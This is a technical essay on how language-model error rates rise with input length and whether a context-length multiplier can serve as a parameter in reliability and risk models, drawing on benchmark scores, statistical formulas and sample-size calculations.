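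| Model | 4,000 to 8,000 | 8,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 to 32,000 | 32,000 to 64,000 | 64,000 to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Phi-3 medium | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-4B (QA-1) | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.07 | – | – |

If each score is based on about 500 questions, chance could explain the variation in the first two rows, but not the last jump for Llama 3.1 70B or the steady rise in Phi-3's multipliers. Phi-3's errors barely increased in the first doubling of length and more than doubled in the last. Qwen3-4B's multipliers fall with length while Phi-3's rise, so no single correction to the formula would work for both models.

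The error rate in this formula eventually passes 100%. Replacing it with the odds of an error avoids that:

ln(E / (1 − E)) = a + b × D.

Each doubling of input length now multiplies the odds of an error by e^b, where e is 2.718, not an error rate. SPAR-H's corrected formula also multiplies the odds when a condition is bad. The best fit for GPT-4 has an odds ratio of 1.24 per doubling, so making the input ten times longer roughly doubles the odds of an error. If attention dilution translated directly into errors, the same increase in length would raise the odds tenfold.

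Using odds does not make the effect more regular. Phi-3's odds ratios run from 1.02 in the first doubling to 4.3 in the last, a wider range than its multipliers. The two formulas also fit GPT-4's scores almost equally well, with maximum errors of 2.6 and 2.9 points.

METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete, applies the log-odds formula to task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed 50% of the time. The odds of failure are four times higher on the longer tasks, so each doubling of task time multiplies the odds by 1.7 to 2.0. These ratios should not be used as estimates for context length, because longer tasks have more steps as well as longer contexts.

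### A threshold beyond which performance collapses

Under a threshold formula, the error rate is constant up to a critical length and jumps to a higher level beyond it. In some cases, the critical length is the end of the context window. In RULER, Together-base, a model with a stated window of 32,000 tokens, scored 33.6 at that length and 0.0 at 64,000. LongLoRA-base, with a window of 100,000, scored 26.1 at 64,000 tokens and 0.0 at 128,000.

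Some apparent thresholds come from how effective length is defined. RULER counts a length as effective if the model still scores above what Llama 2 7B scored at 4,000 tokens, which gives GPT-4 an effective length of 128,000 tokens for question answering. NoLiMa's rule requires 85% of the short-input score. Applied to the same GPT-4 scores, it would give 32,000 tokens if the score at 4,000 tokens is the reference. Both rules reduce a smooth decline to a single number, so analysts should not treat either number as a point where performance suddenly drops.

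*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, from January 2026, claims to have found a threshold in input length beyond which performance drops sharply. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions about short passages from SQuAD and 500 about very long texts from NarrativeQA, leaving every text at its natural length. It scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Average F1 was 0.565 for inputs up to 40% of the 128,000-token window. It dropped from 0.556 to 0.302 as the input grew from 40% to 50%, and stayed near 0.28 after that. The paper puts the threshold at 43.2%, or about 55,000 tokens, and advises users to stay below 40%.

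Texts that are naturally longer may also be harder. The switch between datasets cannot explain a drop at 43% of the window, because the SQuAD passages fill less than 1% of it and the inputs on both sides of the drop are from NarrativeQA. But NarrativeQA contains both film scripts and books, and books tend to be longer, so the kind of text may change at around the length where the score drops.

The analysis was also likely to find a threshold in that region because of how it searched. Four of the five detection methods looked for a peak between 30% and 60% of the window with a lasting fall after it, and the fifth looked between 35% and 55%, so none could have placed the threshold at 10% or 80%. The four share most of their steps, so their close agreement adds little evidence. The paper also excluded every answer with an F1 of exactly 0 or 1, which removed the complete failures and perfect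 answers that a risk analyst most needs to count.

The paper's theoretical explanation is that distant positions become indistinguishable because, by its calculation, one of the rotations in RoPE completes a full turn after about 63,000 tokens. But RoPE rotates each pair of dimensions at a different speed, so two positions look alike only if all the pairs line up again.

Qwen2.5-7B does not show a stable region on other tests either. On QA-1, it had already lost nine points by 32,000 tokens, well short of the supposed threshold. The drop near 55,000 tokens on NarrativeQA may still be real, but the evidence does not support using 40% of the window as a safety limit for other tasks or models.

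### When more context lowers the error rate

All these formulas are for inputs that already contain the evidence. When the evidence is missing, adding text can reduce errors. In the 2023 position experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo made far fewer errors when given only the document that contained the answer than when given no documents, but this gain disappeared when that document was in the middle of a list of 20.

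A company that uses a search program faces this trade-off each time it decides how many passages to supply. Let c be the chance that the N best-matching passages include the evidence, and s the chance that the model answers correctly when they do. If the model never answers correctly without the evidence, the error rate is

E = 1 − c × s.

As N grows, c rises and s falls. The table uses invented numbers.

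| Passages | Evidence included (c) | Correct if included (s) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| 10 | 75% | 87% | 35% |
| 20 | 85% | 83% | 29% |
| 40 | 90% | 78% | 30% |
| 80 | 92% | 72% | 34% |

Adding passages helps as long as c grows by a larger proportion than s shrinks. In this example, the two changes almost cancel out between 20 and 40 passages. A single curve of error against length would hide both effects, and its lowest point would move if the search program improved, even if the language model stayed the same. An analyst can avoid this by modeling missing evidence and misused evidence separately and applying a length factor only to misused evidence.

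Labelled examples are another kind of useful context. Longer inputs in ATLAS's in-context learning test contain more of them, which may be why GPT-5.2 averaged 98.0 on that test across all lengths while its retrieval average fell by 46%.

Some reversals have no such explanation. On RULER's question-answering tasks, Yarn-base scored 29.7 at 4,000 tokens, 23.5 at 8,000 and 29.7 again at 32,000, although the documents added to lengthen the input were irrelevant to the questions. With 500 questions per score, the dip would be about two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

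### Predicting long inputs from short ones

An analyst with a limited budget might test a model up to 32,000 tokens and use the results to estimate its error rates at longer lengths. For the four models with RULER scores, the next table compares measured error rates with predictions from both constant-factor formulas, fitted to the four shortest lengths. Each prediction column lists the constant-multiplier prediction first and the constant-odds-ratio prediction second.

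| Model | 64,000, predicted | 64,000, measured | 128,000, predicted | 128,000, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.2%, 33.9% | 38.4% | 39.2%, 38.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4%, 38.0% | 36.3% | 42.1%, 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.6%, 32.4% | 35.8% | 35.6%, 35.0% | 52.4% |
| Phi-3 medium | 15.2%, 15.1% | 21.4% | 19.2%, 18.6% | 53.9% |

At twice the longest context length in the data, the predictions are within about six points of the measured results. At four times that length, they are still good for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B but miss by 17 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 35 for Phi-3. Before its performance dropped, Llama 3.1 70B had a more reassuring curve than Llama 3.1 8B.

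Extrapolating to even twice the longest tested length is not safe. In Roig's document study, GLM 4.6 scored 46 points lower at 200,000 tokens than the straight line through its results up to 128,000 tokens would predict.

A formula that fits the scores closely can still be unreliable at longer lengths. The next table compares four formulas, each with two constants fitted to all six of GPT-4's scores. The last column gives the error rate each formula predicts at one million tokens. GPT-4 could not accept an input that long, so this column only shows how far the formulas diverge.

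| Formula | Largest miss, 4,000 to 128,000 | Error rate at 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Success follows a power law (k grows as ln(n)) | 3.9 points | 51% |
| Constant odds ratio per doubling | 2.9 points | 58% |
| Constant multiplier per doubling | 2.6 points | 66% |
| Constant chance per token, plus errors unrelated to length | 4.5 points | 94% |

Recent models that score similarly on shorter inputs vary just as much on longer ones. On ATLAS's tests of retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 88.0, 86.0 and 89.4 up to 128,000 tokens. Their averages over the full range imply scores of about 55, 63 and 77 between 128,000 and one million tokens. Inputs that exceed a model's context window may account for part of the gap, but the scores up to 128,000 tokens did not predict it.

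The constant-factor formulas work best between measured lengths. For each of the four RULER models, a straight line in log-odds between the results at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens estimates the error rate at 32,000 tokens to within about two percentage points. The method is less accurate where a collapse begins. A line from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens puts Phi-3's error rate at 64,000 tokens at 30%, but the measured rate was 21%. An overestimate is safer for a risk analyst than an underestimate, but this one is too high only because the line includes the collapse measured at 128,000 tokens.

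## Whether a measured curve can serve as a risk-model parameter

An analyst who has tested her own model on her own task can read error rates off the length curve, and linear interpolation between measured lengths is usually close. A context factor instead takes the ratio of two error rates from one set of tests and applies it to a baseline error rate from another. This works only if errors rise monotonically with length and the ratio stays similar across tasks, models and versions, and in combination with other factors.

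### Multipliers from benchmark averages

Benchmarks rarely report error multipliers, but readers can calculate rough ones from the scores. In ATLAS, Huang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and again over lengths up to a million. GPT-5.2's average on the retrieval test fell from 88.21 to 47.31, so its shortfall from 100 rose from 11.79 to 52.69, which gives a rough error multiplier of 4.5.

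| Model and test | Average to 128,000 | Average to 1 million | Ratio of shortfalls | Ratio without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 88.2 | 47.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2, question answering | 74.9 | 30.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, retrieval | 85.0 | 49.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The average up to a million tokens includes the shorter range, which lowers the ratio. The last column removes this overlap by comparing lengths up to 128,000 tokens with lengths above that. GPT-5.2's ratios also reflect truncation, because inputs at the two longest lengths exceeded its 400,000-token window.

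Both tests mark each answer right or wrong, so the shortfall at a single length is an error rate. The average over lengths is the error rate for a user who is equally likely to submit an input of any length between 8,000 and a million tokens. Few users' inputs are spread that evenly, so these average shortfalls are not the failure probabilities that a particular user would face.

In software engineering, an operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this profile part of its definition of reliability. Suppose a law firm's model fails on 2% of short inputs, 3% of medium ones and 10% of long ones. If 70% of the inputs are short, 25% medium and 5% long, the overall error rate is 2.65%. If the share of long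 inputs rises to 20% and the share of short ones falls to 55%, the error rate rises to 3.85%, even though the model has not changed.

### Stability across lengths and tasks

The condition that errors rise with length holds fairly well. All 26 models in ATLAS had a lower overall average on contexts of up to a million tokens than on contexts of up to 128,000. CodingFleet reproduces OpenAI's scores on MRCR, the test with eight similar passages, for two successive models in seven length ranges. The table adds the ratio of each shortfall to the shortfall at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

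| Length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | Ratio | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 1.0 | 98.1% | 1.0 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 91.4% | 3.2 | 93.0% | 3.7 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 90.5% | 3.5 | 90.0% | 5.3 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 5.2 | 83.1% | 8.9 |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 7.7 | 87.5% | 6.6 |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 16 | 81.5% | 9.7 |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 23 | 74.0% | 14 |

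GPT-5.5's score rises by 4.4 points after 128,000 tokens. If OpenAI used about 100 items per range, as ATLAS does, the rise is less than one standard error, so it gives no reason to reject a steady decline.

The choice of reference length matters more. With 8,000 to 16,000 tokens as the reference, GPT-5.5's ratio at the longest range is 3.7 instead of 14, and GPT-5.4's is 7.4 instead of 23. The error rate at the shortest range is a poor denominator because so few answers fail there. Two failures in 100 items are compatible with a true error rate from 0.2% to 7%.

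The ratios differ widely across tasks, even within one model. In ATLAS, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 31.1% of its reasoning score and 78.7% of its question-answering score over the longer range. Some of that loss came from inputs that did not fit in the model's context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, yet its shortfall grew by a factor of 2.5 on the three basic abilities (retrieval, aggregation and reasoning) and by a factor of 1.3 on the four application tests.

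### Successive versions of a model

The next table applies the same calculation to the three basic abilities for successive models from three developers.

| Model | Shortfall to 128,000 | Shortfall to 1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | 41.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.9 | 53.6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.0 | 22.8 | 2.1 |
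| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.6 | 41.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.6 | 33.8 | 2.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than their predecessors on both short and long inputs, but their ratios of long-input to short-input errors are higher because short-input errors fell by a greater proportion. A higher ratio therefore does not mean that a model has become worse at long inputs.

These results are fairly good support for using a context factor. An analyst who measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's short-range shortfall and kept the old ratio would have predicted 28.9 over the full range, against an actual 33.8. For GPT-5.4, she would have predicted 48.1, against an actual 34.6. That prediction was too high partly because the longest inputs had not fit in GPT-5.2's window. Errors of 14% and 39% are tolerable in many risk models.

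The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was far less tolerable. Between 256,000 and a million tokens, the shortfall from a perfect MRCR score grew by a factor of 2.7 for Opus 4.6 but 1.7 for Opus 4.7, which did much worse at both lengths. An analyst who measured Opus 4.7 at 256,000 tokens and applied the old ratio would have predicted a shortfall of 109% at a million tokens, above the possible maximum of 100%.

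thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a newsletter article, suggests that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large budget for written reasoning, in a way that Opus 4.7 does not support. In that case a setting caused part of the difference. According to All Things How, Anthropic is phasing MRCR out because it considers the test's stacked distractors unrealistic, and prefers GraphWalks, on which Opus 4.7 improved. The same update therefore made the model better or worse at long inputs depending on the test.

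*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, by Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), applies failure rates and human reliability analysis to AI. It treats AI systems as repairable systems that are "better than new" after each repair, since developers intend each release to outperform the last. Developers do not intend this for every task, as Opus 4.7 shows. The paper also compares changes in the data a system receives to ageing. Freezing a model's version does not prevent such changes, because a firm's documents can still change.

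### Reasoning settings, prompts and scoring rules

Turning on reasoning can also change the multiplier. On the three basic abilities in ATLAS, Qwen3.5-397B's shortfall over the full range was 3.0 times its shortfall up to 128,000 tokens with reasoning, and 1.7 times without. The ratios were 1.8 and 1.3 for GLM-5, and 1.4 in both settings for Kimi K2.5. Reasoning lowered Qwen's shortfall from 29.1 to 14.7 up to 128,000 tokens, but only from 49.1 to 44.1 over the full range. An analyst who compared only Qwen's ratios would therefore choose to run it without reasoning, which produces more errors.

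Prompts can have an even larger effect. In the 2023 test with lists of identifiers, repeating the request before the list removed GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias, but doing so had almost no effect in the test with documents.

The same change in a model's behaviour can multiply the failure rate by different amounts under different scoring rules. Suppose an answer contains three facts, and a longer input raises the chance of getting each one wrong from 2% to 4%, independently. If all three facts must be right, the failure rate rises from 5.9% to 11.5%, a factor of 2.0. If two correct facts are enough, it rises from 0.12% to 0.47%, a factor of 3.9. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore define reliability relative to a stated definition of failure and a scoring process that may itself make errors.

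### The same loss on different scales

Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens in ATLAS, the score falls sharply for both Claude Opus 4.5, from 66.4 to 54.4, and GLM-4.7, from 30.1 to 7.0. These two drops look very different depending on the scale.

| Measure of the change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 12.0 | 23.1 |
| Share of the score lost | 18% | 77% |
| Ratio of shortfalls | 1.36 | 1.33 |
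| Odds ratio | 1.7 | 5.7 |

By share of the score lost, GLM-4.7 suffered four times as much. By the ratio of shortfalls, the two models suffered about equally, because GLM-4.7 already had a shortfall of 69.9 and could not go above 100. (The overall score combines several tests, so the last two rows only illustrate the scales and do not measure failure probabilities.)

A multiplier may therefore look stable across models because of this ceiling. In that case, a risk analyst could not assume that it holds for a model or task with few errors, which is where the analyst would want to use it.

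### From high error rates to low ones

To apply GPT-5.2's retrieval result to a task on which the model fails 0.1% of the time with short inputs, an analyst has to decide which quantity stays constant.

| Assumption about the longer input | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| It multiplies errors by 4.5 | 0.45% |
| It multiplies the odds of an error by 8.3 | 0.83% |
| It reduces the success rate by 46% | 46% |

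All three assumptions reproduce the benchmark result, but their highest prediction is about 100 times their lowest. The first assumption fits if length worsens whatever already causes failures on short inputs. The last assumption fits if length adds a separate cause of failure, such as overlooking the passage, that is equally likely on easy and hard questions.

The ATLAS averages give some indication of how multipliers vary with the baseline. The next table groups all 26 models by their shortfall on the three basic abilities at up to 128,000 tokens, and compares that shortfall with the one at up to a million tokens.

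| Shortfall to 128,000 | Models | Ratio of shortfalls: range | Ratio: median | Odds ratio: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 9 | 2.0–3.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 20 to 35 points | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Over 35 points | 14 | 1.2–1.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Models that made fewer errors on shorter inputs had larger multipliers, and the top group's multipliers did not overlap with the others'. This is partly because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits the multiplier of a model that already fails often. But the odds ratio has no such limit, and it also falls as errors on shorter inputs increase. A multiplier measured on a model that fails often would therefore have been too low for a model that rarely fails.

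However, a pattern across models need not hold across tasks. In Rodionov and colleagues' padding tests, two models lost most of their accuracy on the medium and hard problems. An easy task may leave a model enough margin that a longer input makes no difference. None of the 26 models had a shortfall below 10 points, so these figures cannot show whether a task with an error rate of 0.1% would leave that much margin.

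### How many questions a test needs

With 100 questions and an error rate of 10%, the 95% interval is about six percentage points either way. To compare two error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of questions needed at each length is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The constants give a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

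| Increase in error rate | Questions at each length |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

The multiplier is 2 in every row, but each tenfold reduction in the error rate requires roughly ten times as many questions. At 100,000 tokens each, 23,500 long inputs contain 2.35 billion tokens, which would cost about $23,500 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, excluding output. Writing that many questions with known answers would probably cost more. Software can generate them from templates, as in Roig's document study, but the result then applies to generated documents.

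Asking the same questions at both lengths reduces the number of questions needed. In the most favourable case, the model gets every question it missed with a short input wrong with a long one too, and about 7,900 questions are enough. Repeating a smaller set many times is a weaker substitute because it gives a precise error rate for those questions but little information about others.

As the blog Future Ethics explains, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its generalized accuracy. It warns that evaluators often calculate a confidence interval for one and report it for the other. A risk model needs the generalized accuracy.

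### The case for a local factor

A context factor is most likely to work as a risk-model parameter when the analyst fixes the model version, task, prompt and scoring rule, and stays within the range of lengths she has tested. Most of the instability described above comes from changing one of these conditions.

She can also state the multiplier with an interval. If separate large samples give 100 failures with short inputs and 200 with long ones, the multiplier is 2, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.5. With 10 and 20 failures, the interval is about 0.9 to 4.3. Even the wider interval shows how uncertain the multiplier is, whereas HEART gives no uncertainty for its overload multiplier of 6.

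In a related argument for local claims, Arbuzov and colleagues hold that no finite list of errors and remedies can make a model reliable on every task, but that people can catalogue the errors in one bounded kind of task and check how many their remedies cover. They cite a finding that two error types accounted for 86.35% of 14 models' failures on the HumanEval programming test. But one of the two, AssertionError, usually means only that the program returned a wrong result in such a test. A short catalogue of this kind does not show why the model failed or whether a longer input would make it fail more often.

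The narrow version is also of limited use, because if the model, task, setup and lengths are all fixed, the analyst has already measured the error rate on long inputs. Dividing that rate by the baseline and then multiplying by the same baseline returns the original rate. The multiplier is useful only if the baseline changes but the ratio stays the same. For example, a firm that moves from clean contracts to poorly scanned ones could retest only the short inputs and use the multiplier to estimate the error rate on long ones.

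### The case against it

That use requires the multiplier to stay the same when other conditions change, and the evidence is least favourable on this point. In the 2023 experiment, extra documents did the least harm when the answer came last, and in several later experiments distractors did more harm in longer inputs. Poor scans might also do more harm in longer inputs. If so, an analyst who multiplied the separate effects of scan quality and length could understate the risk.

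A second objection is that accuracy can collapse beyond the tested lengths, while an interval around the multiplier covers only sampling error at those lengths. In Roig's study, GLM 4.6 lost more than half of its accuracy between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, although both lengths fit within its context window. No plausible interval from the shorter tests would have included that drop.

The factor also goes out of date quickly. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a survey for American defence testers, notes that small changes to a system can noticeably change its performance. She advises testers to hold the system fixed during a test and to repeat the test after each system update. Repeating a comparison at low error rates would take thousands of questions each time. Her suggested test factors include distractor documents, sorted by whether recognising them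 takes reasoning, but not input length.

### Separate slopes for models and tasks

One alternative is to keep the idea of a length effect but let its size vary. The log-odds formula then has a separate starting point and slope for each model m and task t:

ln(E / (1 − E)) = a(m, t) + b(m, t) × D,

where E is the error rate and D the number of doublings in length. The slope has four parts:

b(m, t) = b + u(m) + v(t) + w(m, t).

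In this formula, b is the average slope, u is how far the model departs from it, v is how far the task does, and w is the remaining difference specific to that combination of model and task. Fitting the formula to many models and tasks gives an estimate of how much u, v and w vary. If w varies little, an analyst can predict the slope for an untested combination from the model's results on other tasks and other models' results on the same task; otherwise she has to test the combination itself.

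Statisticians call this a hierarchical or mixed model. It uses data from all groups to estimate each one, and the fewer results a combination has, the more its estimate moves towards the average. The UK's AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a framework of this kind, because conventional methods overfit evaluation data and do not track uncertainty through its levels of questions, subject areas and models.

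A single factor would achieve little because the slopes vary so much between models. From 4,000 to 128,000 tokens on RULER, the odds of an error rose about 2-fold for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.6-fold for GPT-4, 4-fold for Llama 3.1 70B and 16-fold for Phi-3 medium. (Phi-3's figure covers all 13 tasks, and the others cover question answering.) If the logarithms of these ratios followed a normal distribution with the mean and spread of these four models, the ratio for 95% of new models would fall between 0.7 and 26. Four models are too few to estimate that range well, so the true uncertainty is wider.

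*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to 29,923 agent results from 54 models, 13 scaffolds (the software that runs an agent) and 1,117 tasks. It has separate terms for the benchmark, the task, the model, the scaffold and several of their combinations. The results cover at most 4% of the possible combinations of model, scaffold and task, so the method has to share information between them. Its terms raise or lower the success rate, but none estimates how that rate changes with context length.

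*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared several statistical models of agents' success. The best one let the effect of an agent's abilities differ between environments. When the researchers predicted each result without using it in the fit, the predictions explained over 95% of the variation in average success between tasks. But the fit still included other results from the same task, so the test does not show how well the model would predict an untried task.

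### A tested maximum length

The operator can instead choose a length limit, test the system up to it, and have the software refuse longer inputs. The risk model then needs an error rate only for inputs within the limit. A limit of 128,000 tokens would have kept both GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 from reaching the lengths at which their accuracy collapsed.

Testing only up to a limit also uses fewer tokens. In ATLAS, inputs of a million tokens account for about 45% of all the tokens, while all the tests up to 128,000 tokens together account for about a fifth. Huang and colleagues suggest testing at 128,000 tokens alone to screen new models and to detect when an update has made a model worse, but not for systems that will receive longer inputs.

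A limit leaves the problem of files that exceed it. If the software splits a file into k pieces, one piece contains the evidence and the others do not. Let p be the chance of an error on the piece with the evidence, and f the chance that the model invents an answer from a piece without it. If any invented answer counts as a failure, and the pieces fail independently, the total error rate is

P = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − f)^(k − 1).

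With p = 3%, f = 2% and three pieces, the error rate P is 6.8%. Splitting the file is then worthwhile only if using the whole file would give an error rate above 6.8%. Splitting works poorly for questions that require combining facts from different pieces.

### Testing at the operating length

The most direct method is to run the system on a sample of real inputs, at the lengths and in the proportions that users submit, and count the failures. This needs no multiplier, reference length or assumption about interactions. About 300 answers without an error are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the system's error rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

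Those numbers assume that failures are independent, but failures on questions about the same document tend to occur together. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes on the same document, 3,000 questions carry about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. Huang and colleagues widen their intervals for this reason on two tests whose items share a text.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues convert such results into the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed, which is often what an operator wants to know. If every error rate was equally plausible before testing, and N tests produced no failures, that probability is (N + 1) / (N + n + 1). So after 3,000 successful tests, the chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks without a failure is 75%. Their full method uses a range of starting assumptions instead of one, and gives a range of probabilities.

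They explicitly exclude long-context and agentic workflows in which one task affects the next through memory or tools, because the formula needs independent tasks. O'Brien likewise tells testers to check that earlier prompts left in the context window do not influence later ones. A task that uses a 300-page contract in a fresh session can still be independent, since the exclusion concerns dependence between tasks, not input length. Agent runs can also be independent if each whole run counts as one task and starts from a clean state, with no files or summaries carried over from earlier runs.
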